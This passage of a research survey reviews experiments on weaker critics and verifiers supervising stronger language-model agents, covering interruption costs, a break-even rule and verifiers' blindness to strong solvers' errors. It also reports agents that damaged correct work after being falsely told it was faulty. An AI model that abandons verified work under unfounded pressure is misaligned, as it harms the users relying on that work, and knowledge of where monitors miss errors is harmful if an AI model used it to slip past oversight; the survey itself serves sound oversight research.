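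The extra runs also make the comparison uneven, because Peng and Lai did not give the single agent an equal budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single models and teams of models equal budgets of reasoning tokens on questions that need several facts. The single model generally matched or beat the teams, except at the smallest budget. Their models had no search tool, so the result may not carry over to search agents.

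### Whole records against single steps

A supervisor that reads the whole record can catch errors that the HAPS teacher could not, such as the answer "Kesten" in the lighthouse example. It also makes one decision per run instead of one per search, so it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

Access to the record seems to help. Wu and Cardie's judge read the records of two GPT-4o-mini agents and scored 42.2, while a judge that saw only the agents' answers scored 37.4. But the first judge could also write its own answer when it rejected both agents' answers, and this produced ten right answers where both agents had failed. Those ten answers add two points on 500 questions, so reading the records may account for only a little over half of the 4.8-point gap.

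The drawback is that a fault found at the end is harder to trace to its source. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of reading on 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents. GPT-4o read each log either all at once or step by step, stopping at the first step it judged mistaken. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it was not given the right answer to the task.

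| | Whole log | Step by step | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the agent at fault, automatically designed teams | 51.1% | 26.0% | 29.1% |
| Names the agent at fault, hand-built team | 53.4% | 32.8% | 12.0% |
| Finds the decisive step, automatically designed teams | 13.5% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| Finds the decisive step, hand-built team | 3.5% | 8.8% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log was much better for identifying the responsible agent, and reading step by step was somewhat better for finding the exact step. Neither method was good at finding the step, and both did worse than guessing on the automatically designed teams. Step-by-step reading also used about five times as many tokens on the hand-built team's logs (87,720 against 17,106). Some of those logs ran to 130 steps, and accuracy was lower on longer logs. HotpotQA runs are much shorter. Peng and Lai found that their agents gained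 little after about ten steps, so finding the faulty step should be easier. However, every log in the test came from a failed run, and a supervisor must first decide whether anything went wrong.

A supervisor that blames the wrong step will probably give poor advice, and agents may not make full use of even good advice. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models given high-quality feedback over several rounds still levelled off below the score they should have been able to reach.

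Stepping in earlier does not guarantee a better result. In *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026) built a checker that compares the facts a question requires with those in the retrieved passages and those in the agent's reasoning. Its feedback can flag missing evidence, evidence the agent has but overlooked, or an unsupported claim, each of which calls for a different remedy. On 500 HotpotQA questions, feedback after each step lowered a ReAct agent's exact match from 42.0 to between 39.0 and 40.4, depending on the size of the model that extracted the facts. Search-R1, an agent trained to search, rose from 56.6 to between 57.4 and 57.8. Jeon and colleagues think the ReAct agent did worse because the feedback arrived mixed in with the search results, but all these changes are small enough to be chance.

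Their data also show a drawback to judging records by the quality of the reasoning. About a fifth of Search-R1's correct HotpotQA answers rested on at least one flawed step, most often a claim with no evidence behind it. A supervisor that insists on sound reasoning would be right to reject those records, but each retry could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Exact match scores only the final answer, so it gives no credit for better reasoning, although a user who needs to trust the reasoning might think the retry worthwhile.

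### What a reader without search cannot check

Peng and Lai's supervisor has to judge whether a record is complete, but it can compare the record only with the question and its own knowledge. It cannot check whether a better page exists or read further down a page. If the agent read only the opening sentences and a later one corrects them, the supervisor will miss the correction.

Tran and Kiela use a result from information theory that makes this limit precise. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the record, and M whatever a second model writes after reading it. If M depends on Y only through C, then

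I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A comment on the record can't contain more information about the answer than the record does. It can still be useful, because agents overlook things in their own records, and because a retry can bring in new passages.

The supervisor's memory is the exception, since it can provide information that isn't in the record. In one of Wu and Cardie's examples, the question asked who co-starred in *Armed and Dangerous* with the actor who appeared in all eight *American Pie* films. Both agents identified the actor, Eugene Levy, but not his co-star. The judge supplied the right name, John Candy, partly from memory. A weaker supervisor will usually have less knowledge to draw on.

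Errors are especially hard to catch when the agents agree. Wu and Cardie's judge chose correctly in 48 of the 53 cases where exactly one agent was right, but corrected none of the 115 where both gave the same wrong answer. Peng and Lai's bold and cautious agents have different instructions but run on the same model, so they may misremember the same fact or misread the same passage, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it looks.

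A judge can also mistake thin research for careful research. Wu and Cardie had their judge assess the claim that *The Road to El Dorado* stars Jim Cummings. One agent made an extra lookup, found that Cummings voices Hernán Cortés in the film, and concluded that the evidence supported the claim. The other missed this and answered that there was not enough information. The judge sided with the second agent, even though it had just read the record of the first agent's lookup.

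## A small critic that interrupts stronger search agents

Tian and colleagues ran no agent without a teacher, and Peng and Lai published only average scores, so neither experiment shows how many right answers are lost because of a supervisor. Rakshith Vasudev, Melisa Russak, Dan Bikel and Waseem Alshikh measured this in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (February 2026). They ran three agents on the same tasks with and without a small critic that could interrupt them, and counted the tasks that succeeded only with the critic and those that succeeded only without it. The critic was very good at predicting failure, with an AUROC of 0.936, but on HotpotQA it never raised an agent's score and lowered one agent's score by 26 points.

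### A critic that predicts failure

The agents were Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, and two much larger models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. All three ran in smolagents, an open-source framework in which agents act by writing short pieces of code. The critic had 0.6 billion parameters. "Weaker" here means smaller, though a model of that size would almost certainly answer fewer of the questions too.

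At each step the critic reads the record and estimates the probability that the run will fail. If the estimate exceeds 0.6, the program interrupts the agent. In the version the paper calls ROLLBACK, the program undoes the agent's last action. In the other, APPEND, it leaves the action in place and adds a warning that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure". The warning includes a request to reconsider but no reason.

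That wording is misleading. Vasudev and colleagues trained the critic on the final outcomes of runs, so it learned to predict whether a run will end well, not whether an action is good. Suppose agents usually fail questions about obscure buildings. When an agent starts on the lighthouse question by searching for the Halvorsen Lighthouse, the critic may correctly predict failure, even though the search is the right step. The program would then undo it. The critic may also let a bad step pass in a run that it predicts will succeed.

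Vasudev and colleagues tested each kind of interruption with the critic's raw estimates and with calibrated ones. Calibration adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the runs given a 0.7 probability of failure do fail. They divided the log-odds of failure by a number fitted to each agent: 1.05 for MiniMax, 2.27 for Qwen and 8.81 for GLM. This doesn't change how the critic ranks an agent's runs, only the raw estimate needed to trigger an interruption. With a fixed cut-off of 0.6, that estimate must exceed about 0.60 for MiniMax, 0.72 for Qwen and 0.97 for GLM. Calibration reduced interruptions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM and from 2.36 to 1.74 for Qwen, but hardly changed them for MiniMax (2.78 to 2.71).

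### How often an agent must fail before interrupting it pays

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone. The recovery rate r is the share of those tasks that it solves when the critic can interrupt, and the disruption rate d is the share of the tasks it solves alone that it then fails. Out of all tasks, the critic rescues p·r and spoils (1 − p)·d, so the success rate changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d.

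This is positive when p·r > (1 − p)·d. Adding p·d to both sides gives p(r + d) > d, so interrupting pays when

p > d/(r + d).

If the recovery and disruption rates are equal, the critic helps overall only if the agent fails more than half of its tasks. For an agent that fails only 30%, the recovery rate must be more than 2.3 times the disruption rate. Weak supervisors therefore have more difficulty helping strong agents, which have fewer failures to recover from and more successes to disrupt. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) derives the same rule for repairing single answers to financial questions, but replaces p with the share of required facts that a draft gets wrong or leaves out.

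When the rates and the score come from the same tasks, the formula only restates the observed change in score. In one pass through 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly alone. With the critic, it lost 11 of those and gained 7 others, which left 54. The rates are r = 7/42 and d = 11/58, and the formula gives the same change, −4 points. It predicts a change only when rates measured on a few tasks are applied to others.

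Vasudev and colleagues did this with a pilot of 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions of rooms and moves objects around. The failure rate was 0.89, the recovery rate 0.12 and the disruption rate 0.56. The break-even failure rate was therefore 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 0.82, and the expected change was

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045,

a gain of about 4.5 points. Since 0.89 is above 0.82, the rule recommends using the critic.

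The pilot is weaker evidence than these decimals suggest. If each task counts once, the rates amount to about five tasks rescued and three spoiled, a difference that chance could easily produce. A pilot of this size can warn of a disaster, but it can't confirm a small benefit. The disruption rate comes from only five or six successes, but with so few to spoil, the pilot would still show a net gain at any disruption rate up to 0.97. The recovery rate matters much more. If it were 0.07 instead of 0.12, the gain would disappear.

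In the full test, on 202 ALFWorld tasks with three runs each, all four versions of the critic raised Qwen's score, and both versions tried with GLM raised GLM's. Uncalibrated warnings to Qwen produced the largest gain, 2.8 points, from 35 successes in 606 runs to 52 (reported p = 0.014). Vasudev and colleagues correct for testing several versions, and with four versions the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0125. If 0.014 is the uncorrected figure, it narrowly misses that threshold. Undoing actions with a calibrated critic, the method they recommend for pilots, gained about one point with Qwen and 0.3 with GLM. The pilot's prediction was probably right in direction, but it overestimated the gain.

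The rule also implies that interruption can't help where recovery is impossible. Vasudev and colleagues checked this on coding tasks that allowed one attempt and no tools. Although Qwen alone failed 90% of them, warnings left its score at 10.0% and undoing lowered it to 7.8%. With 90 runs per version, that drop could be chance.

### Scores with and without the critic

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs of each task. HotpotQA had 100 tasks. GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that call for web search and other tools, had 30.

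| Benchmark and agent | Alone | Undo, raw | Undo, calibrated | Warn, raw | Warn, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| HotpotQA, GLM | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GAIA, GLM | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| GAIA, MiniMax | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
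| ALFWorld, Qwen | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | – | – |

On HotpotQA and GAIA, the critic lowered the score in 23 of 24 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Its best results on HotpotQA were a loss of 2.3 points for Qwen, no change for GLM and a loss of 26 points for MiniMax. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that the HotpotQA test could reliably detect differences of about 5 points and the GAIA test differences of about 12. Most of the drops for Qwen and GLM are smaller than that, so chance could explain many of them individually, though it is less likely to explain why nearly all the scores fell. MiniMax's losses are far too large to be chance, and they reached 35 points on GAIA, more than the 26-point maximum given in the paper's abstract.

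This harm was hard to predict from the critic's accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.982 on Qwen's runs, 0.966 on GLM's and 0.897 on MiniMax's. MiniMax, the agent it harmed most, had the lowest of these, but an AUROC of 0.897 would normally count as very good. Interrupting less often did not clearly help. The paper's discussion credits calibration with protecting GLM, and GLM did score 4.5 to 7.8 points higher on GAIA with calibration, but with 30 tasks that could be chance. On HotpotQA, GLM scored slightly lower with calibration, even though the calibrated critic interrupted it 71% less often.

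MiniMax mostly failed by giving no answer, because the critic's interruptions kept it working until it ran out of steps. The share of HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1% when the critic could interrupt. Among the runs that did end in an answer, about 66% were right without the critic and between 64% and 71% were right with it, so the critic did not make MiniMax's answers less accurate.

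Changing the program may be an easier way to fix that problem than improving the critic. The program could have made MiniMax submit its best guess on the last step, or not counted interrupted steps against the limit. Vasudev and colleagues deliberately kept their interruptions simple, and they tested only one agent framework, smolagents, so some of MiniMax's collapse may come from how that framework handles an agent that has run out of steps.

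### Interruptions at steps 0 and 1

On every HotpotQA task that the critic caused the agent to fail, the agent working alone had answered correctly at step 0 or step 1 (the paper numbers steps from zero). By then it had searched at most once, and it was usually answering from memory.

One question was which Cantonese slang term can mean "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Alone, Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo". When the critic interrupted it three times, Qwen became less certain and finally gave the term in Chinese characters, which the program marked wrong. Another question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted at step 0, so the agent ran a search. The search triggered another interruption, and the cycle continued until the agent had used 18 steps without submitting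 an answer. In a third case, a single interruption led Qwen to submit a line of code comparing two authors' numbers of bestsellers instead of the correct answer, "yes".

Early interruptions also helped some runs, in much the same way. Asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, Qwen guessed Carter at step 0. After three interruptions, it had searched for the answer and correctly switched to Seals. On a question about a programme that ran from 1962 to 1999, it also corrected its guess from *Saturday Night Live* to *The Late Late Show*. In these examples, the interruptions worked as an instruction to search instead of relying on memory. That helps only when the remembered answer is wrong; otherwise it gives the agent more chances to make a mistake.

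The critic has little information for telling these cases apart. At step 0, its input is the question and one action, with no search results, so its estimate probably depends largely on how hard the question looks. With 0.6 billion parameters, it is also unlikely to have memorized which *Roseanne* star was in *Scream 2*.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend not interrupting before step 2, and estimate that this would recover two or three points. The evidence for blaming the early steps is somewhat weaker than it looks, because if most of the agents' right answers came at steps 0 and 1, most of the spoiled ones would too. And when the program interrupted Qwen only after step 5, too late to affect an immediate answer, the agent scored 53.0 on HotpotQA, four points below its score alone. That gap could be chance, but late interruptions may also do harm of their own.

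Delaying interruptions hurts on tasks where agents usually fail. On ALFWorld, Qwen scored 5.8 alone, 5.8 with late warnings and 4.3 with late undoing, so the small benefit of interrupting disappeared. No agent can complete a household task from memory, so an early interruption is less likely to disrupt a run that was going well, and it leaves more time for the agent to benefit.

### Changing the critic, the threshold and the message

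A larger critic was no better at predicting failure. Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic with 14 billion parameters in four ways. The version trained with the small critic's settings had an AUROC of 0.905, and the best version reached 0.927, compared with 0.936 for the small critic. They suspect that more varied training data would help more than a larger model. But they used only the small critic to interrupt agents, so the experiment doesn't show what a more capable supervisor would have achieved by interrupting them.

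Changing the threshold did not help either. With the critic at thresholds of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, Qwen scored 51, 43, 51, 54, 52 and 48 on HotpotQA, always below the 57.0 it scored alone. The scores show no clear pattern, and one setting that scored 51 here scored 54.7 in the main results, so the top score at 0.7 is weak evidence that it is the best threshold.

The same discrepancy affects the comparison with random interruption. When the program interrupted Qwen at random, but as often as the critic would have, the agent scored 49.0. Vasudev and colleagues compare this with the critic's 51.0 and conclude that most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves, not from poor timing. If the critic's true score is nearer 54.7, its timing improved the score by almost six points over random interruption, but not enough to offset the harm from interrupting. The agent scored 48.3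 when interrupted at random on 20% of steps and 41.7 on 50%, so the number of interruptions clearly matters.

Richer feedback had opposite effects on two agents. Instead of a generic warning, each agent received a short explanation of what might be wrong, which the agent model itself wrote based on the task, the record and the action the critic had flagged. Qwen's HotpotQA score rose from 49.7 to 54.0, still below its score without the critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7 to 24.7. An explanation written on the assumption that something is wrong may be more persuasive than a generic warning, even when nothing is wrong.

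Removing the warning text raised Qwen's score by 2.3 points in the APPEND version and lowered it by 1.0 in the ROLLBACK version. GLM scored about two points lower without the text in both versions. These differences are hard to interpret because GLM's scores with the text were up to 4.3 points higher in this test than in the main results for the same versions.

### Interrupting a run or running it again

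Suppose that the critic could predict failure perfectly and interrupted only the runs that were going to fail. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that undoing actions would then raise the HotpotQA scores by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. If each agent instead ran twice, and a perfect judge picked the better of the two finished runs, the gains would be 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0. (The paper's prose puts the second set at 11 to 17 points, but its table gives these figures.)

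The two ceilings can also be used to calculate recovery and disruption rates for HotpotQA. The gain from perfect prediction equals p·r, and subtracting the actual change in score from it gives (1 − p)·d. The second ceiling gives the rates for a rerun without a critic. If Qwen is right on 57% of questions in each of two runs, and on 68% in at least one of them, then the rerun would "rescue" the 11% that are right only in the second run and "spoil" another 11% that are right only in the first.

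| | Qwen | GLM | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate alone | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Recovery rate, calibrated undo | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Disruption rate, calibrated undo | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Break-even failure rate | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Recovery rate, plain rerun | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Disruption rate, plain rerun | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

For Qwen and GLM, the critic turned about as many right answers wrong as a plain rerun would have, so much of the apparent disruption in those two agents may be ordinary variation between runs. Only MiniMax lost far more right answers than it would have in a rerun. All three agents recovered from failure less often when the critic interrupted than they would have by starting again, perhaps because an interrupted agent still has its earlier mistakes in the record. The proper control for any such experiment would be a second run without the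 critic, matched question by question. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) uses a design close to this, changing one intervention at a time on the same tasks and repeating the runs.

These rates are estimates from averages, and they differ from the counts of rescued and spoiled tasks that Vasudev and colleagues report for HotpotQA and GAIA combined. Those counts are hard to reconcile with the scores, because they show 66 tasks rescued and 31 spoiled for Qwen even though its score fell in every version on both benchmarks.

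The HotpotQA rates also don't carry over to GAIA. Qwen alone fails 81% of GAIA tasks, well above its break-even rate of 49%, so the formula predicts a gain of about 11 points from calibrated undoing. Its score instead fell by 6.7 points. With 30 tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but a gain of 11 points looks unlikely. Vasudev and colleagues warn against using a pilot on one kind of task to predict results on another, and their data seem to support that warning.

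In practice, no method chooses perfectly between two finished runs, and the earlier comparison of retries with and without the reference answer suggests that recognising the right answer is the hard part. Vasudev and colleagues tested their critic as a judge on questions where one run had succeeded and another had failed. It picked the right run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. The samples are tiny, but the results don't support the idea that a critic that fails at interrupting can simply judge finished runs instead.

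Confidence at the end of a run may work better. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five agents, including GLM-4.7, to state their confidence after every step of long web-research tasks. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested, including stated confidence, exceeded 0.60. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, and their confidence in a line they later dropped did little to predict whether the final answer was right. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs included at least one such change.

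Li and colleagues then compared two ways to use the agent's confidence signal. One made the agent pause and reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 80%. The other let it finish and, if its final confidence was below 90%, restarted it and told it that the previous answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate for both models on all three sets of questions. This supports waiting until the agent finishes, but it does not show that a small critic could decide when to restart, because the signal came from the agent itself and not from a weaker supervisor.

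### What an AUROC of 0.94 can hide

A critic can reach a high AUROC without using any information from the run it is watching. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty runs, but it cannot distinguish failed attempts from successful ones at the same task.

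A supervisor deciding whether to interrupt needs to know which attempts are going wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how well this can be predicted on about 80,000 runs by coding agents. A predictor that saw the first five turns of a run had an AUROC of 0.69 over all runs but only 0.54 among runs by the same model on the same task. In another collection of 67,000 runs, the AUROC for the same model and task stayed at about 0.50 even after twenty turns. Predicting failure from each model's failure rate on each task alone gave an AUROC of 0.945 in the first collection, slightly above the critic's 0.936. In their simulations, stopping runs early became worthwhile only once the AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

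None of these papers reports the critic's AUROC on HotpotQA split in this way, so it isn't certain that the critic was mainly recognising hard questions. That explanation would fit its poor choices between finished runs by the same agent, and also the harm at step 0, when it can see little beyond the question's difficulty.

A prediction of failure also doesn't show whether anything can be done about it. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) points out that a coding agent may fail because the task is hard, the model is not good enough, or this attempt went badly. Restarting the same model makes sense after a bad attempt, but if the model is too weak, it makes more sense to switch to a different model.

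Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, responded to Vasudev and colleagues by changing what the monitor learns to predict. They replayed runs to a chosen step and tried each option from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, or giving up. On ALFWorld, among steps with a predicted chance of failure above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and giving up in 48%. Training the monitor to predict how well a handover would turn out, rather than to predict failure, reduced its regret (the average shortfall from the best available option) from 0.51 to 0.09.

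On HotpotQA, where the model's alternative to continuing was to check its own work and answer again, the approach gained 0.019, which is small enough to be chance. The large gains on ALFWorld relied on an expert that could take over and finish the task, which a weaker supervisor cannot do.

### Other agents and other interruptions

*Calibration Is Not Control* and the two papers on coding agents that cite Vasudev and colleagues test their argument in new settings but don't repeat the experiment. The closest in design is *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model monitored much larger coding agents. When it raised an alarm, the program stopped the run and started a new one with the same agent. The new run started from scratch in one version, while in the other the agent could see the stopped run's edits and use or ignore them.

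The results fit the break-even rule closely. The agent, Qwen3.6-27B, failed 33.4% of its tasks alone. At the more sensitive of two settings, the monitor stopped 68% of the runs that would have failed and was allowed to stop 25% of those that would have succeeded. Restarting from nothing rescued about 20% of the stopped runs that would have failed and lost 27.5% of those that would have succeeded. Multiplying these figures gives r = 0.14 and d = 0.07, which puts the break-even failure rate at 0.33. The agent's own failure rate was almost exactly that, and its score barely changed, from 66.6% to 66.8%. Offering the old edits rescued about 29% of the failures and lost only 8.8% of the successes, which lowers the break-even rate to 0.10. The score rose to 71.8%.

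The same alarms from the same small monitor produced either no benefit or a gain of five points, depending on what the program did after an alarm. As with the critic, using a larger model did not improve the monitor's ability to catch failures. A monitor with four billion parameters generally caught fewer than the small one. The recovery method would be harder to copy in a search agent, which leaves no edits behind, although the agent could pass on the pages it has found.

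Wang and colleagues also tried step-by-step advice from Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than their monitor. The advice raised the score of the weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 66.6% to 63.4%. The rule would predict this pattern if the disruption rate stayed about the same while the agent improved.

Frequent interruption did harm elsewhere too. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) compared nine rules for overriding agents that use tools, and found that the rules that intervened more often tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.77). One controller lost about seven points when it could step in throughout a task, but gained about three when a stopping rule cut its interventions from 93% to 23%. In robotics, *RESCUE* (2026) found that, on its two main tests with strong controllers, no monitor did clearly better than never intervening.

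Two experiments had better results with more specific interruptions. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a supervisor with 1.7 billion parameters that rescued eight of 50 coding tasks and spoiled one, raising the agent's total from 15 to 22. The recovery rate was 0.23 and the disruption rate was 0.07, but both come from a very small number of tasks. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), agents received a warning when a tool had failed without reporting an error, usually with a choice of ways to recover. MiniMax M3, a later model from the same family as the agent that collapsed on HotpotQA, went from 5 completed tasks out of 80 to 20, gaining 17 and losing two. Its disruption rate of 0.4 (two of five) was almost as bad as its predecessor's, but the agent had been failing 94% of its tasks, so there were few successes to disrupt.

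Making an agent resist false accusations may be easier than making a critic more accurate. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damaged correct work after someone wrongly told them it was faulty. Under a written rule, an agent could reverse something it had already verified only if it had new evidence that it could check. Across GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, the rule cut all seven measures of this behaviour by more than half. Vasudev and colleagues' warning contained no evidence, so such a rule would have given an agent that had checked its answer grounds to keep it. The rule would not have protected an answer given from memory at step 0, because the agent would not have verified it.

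## Why weaker reviewers miss the errors of stronger models

The small critic in the previous experiments did most of its harm by interrupting runs that were going well. A supervisor can also fail by approving wrong answers, and tends to do so more often as the model it reviews improves. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each as both solver and verifier.

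Their setup is simpler than one with a search agent. The solver writes out its reasoning and an answer to a problem in mathematics, general knowledge or language reasoning. The verifier reads the problem and the response, writes comments, and judges the response correct or incorrect. It has no reference answer and no sources to consult. Every model attempted each of the 4,444 problems 64 times, and a problem's difficulty is measured by the share of right answers, averaged over the models. The verifiers then judged eight responses per problem from each solver, half of them right and half wrong where the solver had produced enough of both.

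### Rejecting right answers to hard problems

Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers as problems got easier, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that, in the study, GPT-4o rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

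Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a verifier that gets the problem wrong will reject a right answer. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and returning either of the two that share a colour works, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models, got this right. GPT-4o wrongly decided that Bob had to return one particular ball, gave the probability as 1/5, and rejected the answer.

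To see how often GPT-4o's mistaken rejections involved errors in its own solutions, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search GPT-4o's reviews for such errors. On hard problems, it found one in 39.1% of the mistaken rejections. Faulty solutions are therefore a major cause, but they explain fewer than half of the cases unless GPT-4.1-mini missed many errors.

A verifier that works this way can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks one of the two wrong ones at random. It rejects every right answer and approves half of the wrong ones, because they match its own choice, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. On hard language-reasoning questions, many of which have three or four options, the verifiers' balanced accuracy fell below 50%.

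### Approving the errors of strong solvers

The solver's ability mattered most for catching errors. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. Qwen3-32B has fewer parameters than Qwen2.5-72B, but it solved about 60% of the problems in one hard band, while Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%. The acceptance rate for correct solutions was mostly above 70% for every solver and rose only a little as solvers improved.

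Strong solvers fail only on harder problems, which could by itself make their errors harder to catch. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every solver got wrong at least once in its 64 attempts, and drew one wrong solution per problem from each solver. The decline also appeared in the other two subjects and with nearly all the verifiers, including two that reason at length before giving a verdict. In mathematics, it persisted with the much larger Qwen3-235B as verifier, and with prompts to check step by step or to solve the problem first.

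The likely reason is that weaker solvers make errors that are visible in their written steps. One problem asks how likely two people are to get an even sum if each picks one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and reached 25/36, with no other mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the omission in its review and approved the answer, even though it solved the problem correctly when reviewing Llama's solution.

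GPT-4.1-mini also searched the wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers, and found fewer in those from stronger solvers. This supports the explanation, but if models have trouble detecting strong solvers' errors, GPT-4.1-mini probably missed more of those errors too, although it was told in advance that every solution was wrong.

Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the decline. If the reference answer is wrong, a strong solver will often give the right answer, the verifier will rightly approve it, and the experiment will count the approval as a missed error. The filter does not remove such problems, because every solver appears to get them wrong. But at least half of the selected problems would need wrong reference answers to explain the whole fall from 68% to 17%, which is hard to believe.

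### When a better verifier helps

The link between solving and verifying ability was strongest on problems of medium difficulty. On problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, a verifier's balanced accuracy rose steadily with its own success rate (correlation above 0.9). In mathematics, a verifier that solved about half of these problems had a balanced accuracy of around 70%, and Qwen3-32B, which solved about 80%, reached 75%.

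On hard problems, being better at solving them made little difference to how well a model judged solutions. Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B had nearly the same balanced accuracy, around 70%, on a band of hard problems where Qwen3-32B's solve rate was 20 points higher. Zhou and colleagues suggest that neither model was good enough at these problems to judge solutions reliably. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about ten points. Solving a problem and finding a subtle flaw in another model's solution seem to be partly separate skills, as the example with the primes suggests.

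### How much an approval is worth

The two rates can be combined with the solver's accuracy to show how far to trust an approved answer. Let p now be the share of answers that the solver gets right (in the break-even rule for interruptions, it was the share the agent got wrong). Out of all answers, the verifier approves p·TPR that are right and (1 − p)(1 − TNR) that are wrong. The accuracy among approved answers is therefore

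p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)).

The table applies this to the two measured error-catch rates, and all the other inputs are invented. The last column shows what would happen if the strong solver's errors were as easy to catch as the weak solver's.

| | Strong solver | Weak solver | Strong solver with visible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's accuracy (p) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Acceptance rate for correct work (TPR) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
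| Error-catch rate (TNR) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Share of answers approved | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy among approved answers | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

For the strong solver, the calculation is 0.76/(0.76 + 0.166) = 0.82, so approval raises the expected accuracy by only two points. For the weak solver, it is 0.425/(0.425 + 0.16) = 0.73, a gain of 23 points, but its approved answers are still less reliable than the strong solver's unchecked ones. The strong solver's gain is small mainly because the reviewer misses most of its errors, though a strong solver also leaves less room for improvement. As the last column shows, approval would add 12 points for the strong solver if the error-catch rate were 0.68.

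*Odds Law* (2026) gives the same rule in terms of odds:

odds after approval = p/(1 − p) × TPR/(1 − TNR).

The second factor measures the verifier's contribution, regardless of the solver's accuracy. It is 1 if the verifier approves everything. In the table, it is 2.66 for the weak solver and 1.14 for the strong one.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as the accuracy among approved answers minus the solver's accuracy. They use it to predict how much accuracy improves when the solver retries until the verifier approves. In a test of 144 solver-verifier pairs, the prediction matched the actual gains well when the solver had up to ten attempts. The prediction works best when each new attempt has a fresh chance of being right. If a solver always fails the same 20% of questions, retrying won't fix them, and the accuracy among approved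 answers rises only because the verifier rejects some of the wrong answers.

### Why a stronger verifier adds little

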